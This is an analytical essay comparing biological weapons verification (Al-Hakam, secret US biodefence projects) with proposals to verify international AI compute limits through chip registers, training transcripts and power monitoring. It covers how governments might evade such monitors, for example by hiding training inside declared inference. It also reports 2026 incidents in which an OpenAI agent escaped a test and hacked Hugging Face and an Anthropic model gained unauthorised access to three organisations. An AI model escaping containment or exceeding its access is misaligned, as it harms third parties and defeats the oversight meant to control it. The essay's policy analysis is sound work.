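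Real indicators aren't independent, however. A laboratory that lawfully studies a deadly disease will have guards, air filters, special waste treatment and medical staff, all for the same reason. If three indicators always appeared together, the second and third would add no information, and the flags would still be right only 4% of the time. A government hiding a programme can also suppress several signs at once. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons, said on the book site Rorotoko that states engage in extensive deception and that offensive programmes have few signatures that are easy to detect.

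Between 1993 and 2000, as part of the work on the verification protocol, fifteen countries reported on trial inspections or similar exercises. The countries included Canada, Brazil and Iran, and the sites included vaccine plants, drug research facilities and defence laboratories. The United States made a few limited visits of its own but did not publish the results. Such trials can show whether a visit is practical and whether a company can protect its secrets, but not how often inspectors would catch cheating, since presumably none of the hosts was cheating.

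In October 2002, after Fidel Castro had declared Cuba's institutes open, an American private group spent three days visiting nine Cuban facilities. These included only five of the eleven relevant institutes that Cuba had listed in its submissions to treaty members. The group never meant the tour to be an inspection, and it was too limited to clear Cuba of having a biological weapons programme.

An experienced inspector can sometimes recognise an offensive programme at a site that lacks the features a checklist would look for. During the American and British visits to Russia in 1993, one team went to a research institute with no large production plant, storage bunkers or weapon-filling lines. The team saw two floors of one of the institute's several dozen buildings, but a very experienced American member concluded from the order in which the laboratories were laid out that they belonged to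 an offensive programme.

The visitor may well have been right, but others would find it hard to check such a judgement, and a government that denied the charge could dismiss it as one person's impression of a floor plan. The team also already knew that the Soviet Union had run a huge weapons programme, and Leitenberg asks how far other intelligence shaped what the visitors thought they saw.

### Al-Hakam

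The best-documented case is Al-Hakam, a site in the desert about 60 kilometres south of Baghdad. Iraq told UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected its weapons programmes from 1991 to 1998, that the plant made single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from microbes. Western intelligence had not specifically identified the site before the 1991 war.

UNSCOM's inspectors first went there in September 1991. They found widely dispersed buildings on a 3-by-6-kilometre site, with a high fence, guard towers and underground cold stores. One inspector, David Kelly, was reasonably convinced that it was a weapons plant, but others who saw the same features disagreed. In their report, the inspectors raised concerns and noted that the plant might have been the next stage of a weapons programme, but they could not settle the matter.

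The team returned in April 1994. According to Guthrie and Perry Robinson's *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (2007), which relies here on a book by the former UNSCOM official Tim Trevan, the team reported that Al-Hakam could not make biological weapons because it lacked proper containment. This infuriated some of the inspectors and UNSCOM's analysts. The inference was poor, since the big programmes of the Second World War had operated with safety standards no better than Iraq's. In May a panel of outside consultants sided with the analysts, but officials at UNSCOM's New York headquarters kept arguing into the autumn.

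The analysts built their case from incomplete evidence. Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of the nutrients in which laboratories grow microbes, and inspectors could find only 22. Iraq said hospitals had used the rest for diagnosis, but the types and amounts were wrong for that, as The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* recounts.

The feed business made little sense either. By Iraq's own figures, the country needed at least 200,000 tonnes of the protein a year, but the largest fermenter it had definite plans for would have made about 500 tonnes a year. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* (2007), a history by the UN commission that succeeded UNSCOM, adds that the plant relied on trucks to bring in its raw materials and that the agriculture ministry did not control it.

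Iraq later said that Al-Hakam also made a biological pesticide. UNSCOM tested samples in 1995 and found that nearly all of the bacteria lacked a gene they needed to kill insects. UNMOVIC acknowledges that an unstable strain might explain this, and most of the other pieces of evidence also had a possible innocent explanation, but Iraq couldn't account for all of them at once. In 1995 it admitted that the protein business was a cover story, and in 1996 it destroyed the plant under UN supervision.

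Richard Spertzel, UNSCOM's chief biological inspector, said that most of UNSCOM's evidence was "fragmentary but collectively could not be explained except by a weapons program". He thought that Iraq might never have confessed if the inspectors had waited for a single conclusive piece of evidence. The case was stronger than a checklist of features such as a fence and a guard tower, because import records, production sums and laboratory tests are much closer to being independent of one another.

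Al-Hakam is still a discouraging precedent for ordinary treaty inspections. UNSCOM had the Security Council's backing, yet it took almost four years to get an admission about a plant it had visited within months of the war. Iraq also could not claim to be doing biodefence, because the UN had barred it from any military biological research, even defensive, without approval. A country free to make that claim could have explained away much of what the inspectors saw. Even after the admission, UNSCOM told the United Nations in 1999 that it could not verify that Iraq's account of the programme was complete.

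### The secret American projects

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times disclosed three secret American projects. All were threat-assessment research, in which a government recreates or studies a possible weapon to learn what to defend against. In Project Clear Vision, a CIA contractor rebuilt a Soviet-designed bomblet and tested how it would scatter its contents, using a harmless substitute. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether anyone would notice. The plant made only a harmless substitute. In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified Russian strain of anthrax and test the American vaccine against it. The Army's infectious-disease institute had earlier declined to repeat this Soviet-era work because it might violate the treaty.

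Participants in Bacchus reportedly concluded that a country or a terrorist could build such a plant undetected. Leitenberg rejected the conclusion about terrorists because professionals had done the work. The result still suggests that inspectors would have difficulty finding small state plants by their outward signs.

The US government maintained that all three projects were lawful because their purpose was defensive. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006), tested each one against the treaty's wording. He thought Jefferson was probably permissible, since it involved tiny quantities and a known threat, and he called the legality of Bacchus "at best questionable". His strongest case was against Clear Vision, because Article I's exception for peaceful purposes does not cover delivery equipment. He argued that a rifle is still designed to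 fire bullets even if its owner means to stir paint with it.

James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, supported this reading. He said that if defence could justify delivery devices, any country could build all the parts of a weapon. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about Clear Vision. A State Department lawyer had objected to the project inside the government, but other officials overruled the objection.

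The United States had also left all three projects out of its yearly CBM declarations. It had not declared two aerosol test chambers in Maryland, of 70 and 155 cubic metres, which began operating around 1992. A third chamber was at the Nevada Test Site. The verification protocol would have required members to report any chamber of 5 cubic metres or more.

Washington had a partial excuse for its omissions, because the declaration form asks only about facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to biodefence. The omissions don't prove that the United States had an offensive programme, and no one has produced evidence of stockpiles or of plans to use such weapons. But a foreign analyst working from a list of indicators would have found secrecy, intelligence agencies, test chambers and a bomblet. Tucker wrote in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004) that Washington would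 almost certainly have accused Iran of breaking the treaty if Iran had secretly done the same things.

American policy had changed by 2004. According to the Acronym Institute, the Pentagon said in 1989 that its programme did "not include the development of any weapons, even defensive ones". In a presentation in February 2004, an officer at a new national biodefence centre summed up the centre's tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel (2004) drew attention to the presentation in *Biodefense crossing the line*, and Enemark observed that the same words would describe an offensive programme.

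The government answered that it would study enhanced organisms only where reliable information suggested that somebody had already made one. That limit is sensible, but foreign governments could not check whether the centre kept to it.

### Openness and its price

Leitenberg wants governments to be open about biodefence. People with long experience in the British, American, Swedish and Russian programmes told him the best way to remove doubt was to let any foreign visitor see the site and hear what went on there. He also wants intelligence agencies kept out of the work altogether. Intelligence services controlled the Soviet and Iraqi programmes at the start, and in 1975 Americans learned that the CIA had kept a collection of pathogens and toxins that the president had ordered destroyed.

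He also favours having outside scientific panels at local, national and international level review risky experiments before they start. The advisory board that the US government announced in 2004 fell well short of this, because it had no binding authority and did not cover classified government research, where the most troubling projects were likely to be.

Leitenberg accepts that openness can spread dangerous knowledge. He harshly criticises the American decision to declassify old weapons reports, which he says would directly help any country starting a programme. Tucker proposed a compromise in which governments declare every project, including classified ones, but leave out the technical details. The United States could have declared all three of its secret projects on those terms without revealing how to copy them.

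Under the compromise, undeclared work would be open to questions, but governments wouldn't always have to answer them fully. On Huxsoll's scheme, a vaccine differs from a weapon in what scientists do to the organism, which is the detail a government would withhold. Inspectors bound to secrecy could examine that detail for everyone else, if governments were willing to let them in. Openness at one site also wouldn't reveal what a government was doing at a site it had kept hidden.

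### Did biodefence spread the weapons?

Leitenberg thought it "extremely probable" that the surge in American research would renew other states' interest in biological weapons, though he admitted that he could have no evidence to confirm a prediction. Tucker explained how this might happen through a "biological security dilemma", in which one country's defensive work looks threatening to its rivals, who start similar work that may in time become offensive.

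The suspicion is real. Alibek recalled that when the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, "we didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement", though he joined the Soviet programme only some years later. Leitenberg found Chinese military and technical writers who believed that the United States had never given up biological weapons. They were writing in 1996 and 2000, before the secret projects came to light and before the great increase in spending, so their suspicion evidently didn't depend on either.

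Twenty-two years on, there is little sign of new programmes. An undated overview by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists seven countries still under suspicion: Egypt, Iran, Israel, Syria, North Korea, China and Russia. American officials were already naming six of them, counting Russia as the Soviet Union, long before the biodefence boom. Washington had avoided naming the seventh, Israel, so its place on a private group's list doesn't point to a new programme. The American charge against Russia also concerns the old Soviet programme.

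So far, the public evidence suggests that the prediction has not come true. That evidence is weak, because outsiders missed most of the Soviet programme for years and could miss a new one. Leitenberg also predicted, more modestly, that the American example would help other governments justify secret work. A European official had the same worry in 2001, saying that the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. This seems likely but is hard to test, since a government with something to hide would probably have called its work biodefence anyway.

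## What does this record imply for verifying international agreements on AI?

Leitenberg's book is connected to AI only through the treaty he wrote about, the BWC. Researchers who want governments to agree limits on AI have looked to older arms agreements, and the BWC is their standard example of a ban without inspections. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare it with four other arrangements, including the nuclear and chemical inspection systems. They conclude that verification is essential, because the BWC relied on members' own reports and the Soviet programme stayed hidden until scientists defected. Their section on the treaty cites other historians but not Leitenberg.

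Their account of the Biological Weapons Convention's later history is slightly confused. They attribute the protocol that Washington rejected in 2001 to VEREX, the expert panel, but diplomats negotiated it afterwards. They also give different reasons for the rejection, citing fears for company secrets in one place and the complaint that violators could still hide in another. American officials made both objections, so anyone designing an AI treaty would have to answer both.

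*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop co-hosted by OpenAI, wrongly states that the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties "all include mechanisms for third-party verification". Only the chemical and nuclear treaties do. The nearest equivalent in the Biological Weapons Convention is a complaint to the UN Security Council, and Russia's complaint in 2022 led to no investigation.

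The error matters because the workshop proposed voluntary measures much like the BWC's yearly declarations. One was the "system card", in which a company describes a model's abilities and limits, but the participants warned that outsiders may struggle to check its contents. The BWC's declarations have the same defect, and the Soviet Union exploited it in 1987.

Wasil and colleagues don't discuss the BWC's wording, its exemption for defensive work or Russia's closed laboratories, so any lesson for AI on those points has to come from comparing the history with the newer proposals.

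### How the proposals would work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, has made an unusually detailed proposal. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would be strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

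Verification would start with a register of chips. Within 120 days, each government would have to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips. It would give an international body the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, then update the list at least every 90 days. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If sales records showed that a company had bought 20,000 chips, say, and inspectors could find only 15,000, its government would have to explain the difference. UNSCOM's analysts used the same reasoning about Iraq's missing growth medium.

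Companies use the same chips to train new models and to run finished ones (inference), so inspectors who find a chip can't tell from that alone what it is doing. To find out, inspectors at a data centre would use cameras and measure electrical power, heat and network traffic. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so inspectors could also require slow links where a company said it was only doing inference.

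Operators would also keep records of their training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes a simple log of each job, which an operator could probably falsify, from a full transcript. A transcript includes the data, the settings, the random starting point and copies of the model saved during training, so inspectors could repeat part of the run and check that the results match.

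Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add a check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips did. Inspectors can estimate that total from measurements such as power use. An accurate transcript that covered only half of the chips' time would fail this check.

The draft treaty would also protect people who report violations. Employers could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them, governments could not punish them, and member states would offer them and their families asylum.

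Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. The last three, which depend on people, could start fairly soon, but a determined government could probably defeat the first three, which are technical, until researchers have made substantial progress.

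That work has begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a data centre's traffic with the outside world for later checking, but the design is still schematic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can detect training in data centres whose operators cooperate, but that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to deceive it. The BWC's trial inspections had the same weakness. A more recent paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), addresses this weakness directly by using recordings of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including some made while the experimenters hid training inside declared inference.

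### The size of a training run

Suppose that a company trains a model with 10^25 operations, ten times the draft treaty's limit. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses for counting. If about 40% of that is useful work, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and the run takes:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 289,000 chip-days

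The company could finish in 29 days with 10,000 H100 chips. The H100 is the draft treaty's unit of measurement, but it is no longer the newest chip. With chips twice as fast, the company would need 5,000 to finish in the same time.

10,000 H100s would cost roughly $300 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. The chips would also need a large building and a lot of electricity, both of which intelligence agencies can look for. A small biological plant is much harder to find because, like the one in Project Bacchus, it can use the same equipment as thousands of lawful sites.

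However, the advantage shrinks quickly as runs get smaller. The last column of this table gives Scher and colleagues' rough judgement of how hard a cluster of each size would be to find.

| Operations in the run | Chip-days | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 289,000 | 10,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| 10^24 | 28,900 | 1,000 | Unclear |
| 10^23 | 2,890 | 100 | Approaching "quite difficult" |

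So the draft treaty sets its limit at about the point where its drafters become unsure that inspectors could find a violator. The drafters would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and domestic police to find smaller clusters.

Better algorithms would make the problem worse. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in less than seven months at the fastest. A fixed limit on computing would allow more and more capable models, and a government that kept lowering the limit would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters.

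Developers may also learn to spread one large run across many small sites. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or reducing their permitted size, but a lower size limit would require inspectors to visit many more buildings.

Another weakness is that a developer can improve a model after its initial training, either by training it further or by letting it work longer on each question. The draft treaty limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. A model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. Barnett adds that the largest openly available models fit in about a terabyte of storage, and that a government might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy.

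At this stage AI seems to lose most of its advantage over biology for verification. A dangerous model, like a culture of microbes, would be small, easy to hide and easy to multiply. The large data centre that inspectors could have found would no longer be necessary.

### A limit on quantity instead of purpose

The BWC bans germs that have no peaceful justification, and its members have long argued about what counts as justified. A limit on training compute would leave the parties to an AI agreement less room for such disputes. Scher and colleagues make this case for numerical limits in general, citing a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

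Their draft also presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation intends to build superintelligence. The United States defended its secret biodefence projects by pointing to their purpose, but a government caught with an illegal training run could not use that defence. For verification, this presumption is probably the draft's greatest improvement on the BWC.

The numerical limit is only a stand-in for the danger, so a government could stay within it and still produce something dangerous, or break it with a harmless model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they say that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can check, while AI researchers have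 no comparable way to detect harmful results in advance.

The draft's exceptions also depend on the purpose of the work. The international body could permit larger runs for medicine, self-driving vehicles or safety testing. The draft would ban research that materially advances towards superintelligence, while allowing work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. Researchers and officials could argue about where that line falls, much as biologists have argued about where defensive work ends. The main safeguard is that a developer would need permission before a large run, whereas under the BWC each government judges its own biodefence work.

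A dispute in the European Union shows how much can depend on a research exemption. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU's AI Office judged both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and then asked them for information.

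Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* for The Next Web that some argue its research exemption puts the companies' internal testing outside the law. In December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

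The argument resembles the American defence of threat-assessment research. AI companies test whether their models can hack so that they can guard against hacking. In both cases, the work can do harm or alarm outsiders even if its protective purpose is sincere. A broad exemption would leave regulators with little power over a company's strongest models before release, which is when some of these accidents happened. The comparison is limited, though, because the EU has a regulator that can demand documents and impose fines, and the BWC has never had one.

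### Company secrets and closed sites

In 2001, American officials worried that inspectors would expose drug companies' secrets. AI companies have more to lose in one respect, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the product itself.

Baker and colleagues describe a possible answer, Confidential Computing. The company and the inspectors agree on a test program. The company then supplies its model in encrypted form, the program runs inside protected hardware, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version with Anthropic. It is hard to imagine an equivalent for a visit to a biological laboratory, where inspectors inevitably see the equipment and how the staff use it. However, Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, so companies would have reason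 to be wary.

Military sites are harder to verify. Russia let foreign visitors into its civilian institutes but kept its military laboratories closed. Barnett warns that governments might also refuse to include military data centres in a register of chips, or to let inspectors into classified AI research. The draft treaty would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automatic monitoring there. Armed forces might refuse anything more intrusive, but Russia's example suggests that other countries would be most suspicious of those sites.

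The draft relies heavily on people to find hidden programmes. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Barnett thinks there are so few top researchers that a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project unnoticed. That would be less true if AI systems could do the research themselves.

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Vladimir Pasechnik did not defect until 1989, well over a decade after its great expansion. An offer of asylum helps only those who can leave the country. It also seems optimistic to treat whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence as three largely independent layers of verification. All of them depend partly on whether the same employees will talk, so a government that frightened its staff could weaken all three at once.

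Even good evidence achieves little if nobody acts on it. Under the draft treaty, every member of an executive council would have to agree to an inspection of a suspected site, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of itself, as the Soviet Union could at the Security Council. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having both countries run their own verification and receive all the data the international body collects.

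Britain and the United States protested to Mikhail Gorbachev about the Soviet biological weapons program mostly in private, because they had other business with him. The United States and China would have at least as many other interests to protect in a dispute over an AI agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that breaking such an agreement would mainly damage a country's reputation, but a private complaint does little of that damage.

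A stronger rule might not be enough either. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot refuse a short-notice "challenge" inspection. Yet Wasil and colleagues report that Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and that the matter was still largely unresolved in 2024, partly because of Russia's vetoes at the Security Council. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly burdensome responses, starting with requests for clarification, then focused investigations, then temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Agreeing on these steps in advance would make it more awkward for governments to do nothing, but would not prevent them from doing so.

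### Where the comparison breaks down

President Nixon gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it, which suggests that he did not think them worth much. But AI already earns companies a lot of money and may bring military advantages. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead in AI. Governments would probably find such an agreement harder to accept than the BWC, and they would have more to gain from cheating.

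On the other hand, AI depends on far fewer suppliers than biology does. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. A government that wanted fermenters or growth medium could buy them from many more suppliers. But China is building its own chip industry, so this concentration may not last.

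Nuclear and chemical treaties are also evidence that rival governments can accept inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems. Under weaker earlier systems, inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb before governments strengthened the system. Baker infers that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

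This is encouraging, though the record leaves out any failures that nobody has discovered. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also reports doubts among other scholars, who point out that AI is software, changes quickly and has many developers. Inspections can also stop when relations sour, as when Russia halted those under its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in August 2022.

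Nuclear arms control seems the better guide to verifying limits on large training runs, which need scarce and expensive equipment that inspectors can count, while biological arms control is the closer comparison for small clusters, research and finished models. An agreement that covered only the large runs would be easier to verify, but it would steadily lose value as algorithms improved.

Baker argues for developing inspection methods and a limited system early, because all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. Two years later, Baker and colleagues wrote that research at that time would decide whether governments had "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies" when they considered verification. The BWC gives this view some support, since President Trump announced an AI system to verify the treaty before anyone had one to offer, and little followed. But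 having the tools doesn't guarantee a treaty. The VEREX panel had found useful measures by 1993, and the protocol still failed.

There is now some demand for the tools. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the idea. Inspectors would examine these people's own work, so their support matters. But they cannot open military data centres to inspectors, and no government has yet offered to.
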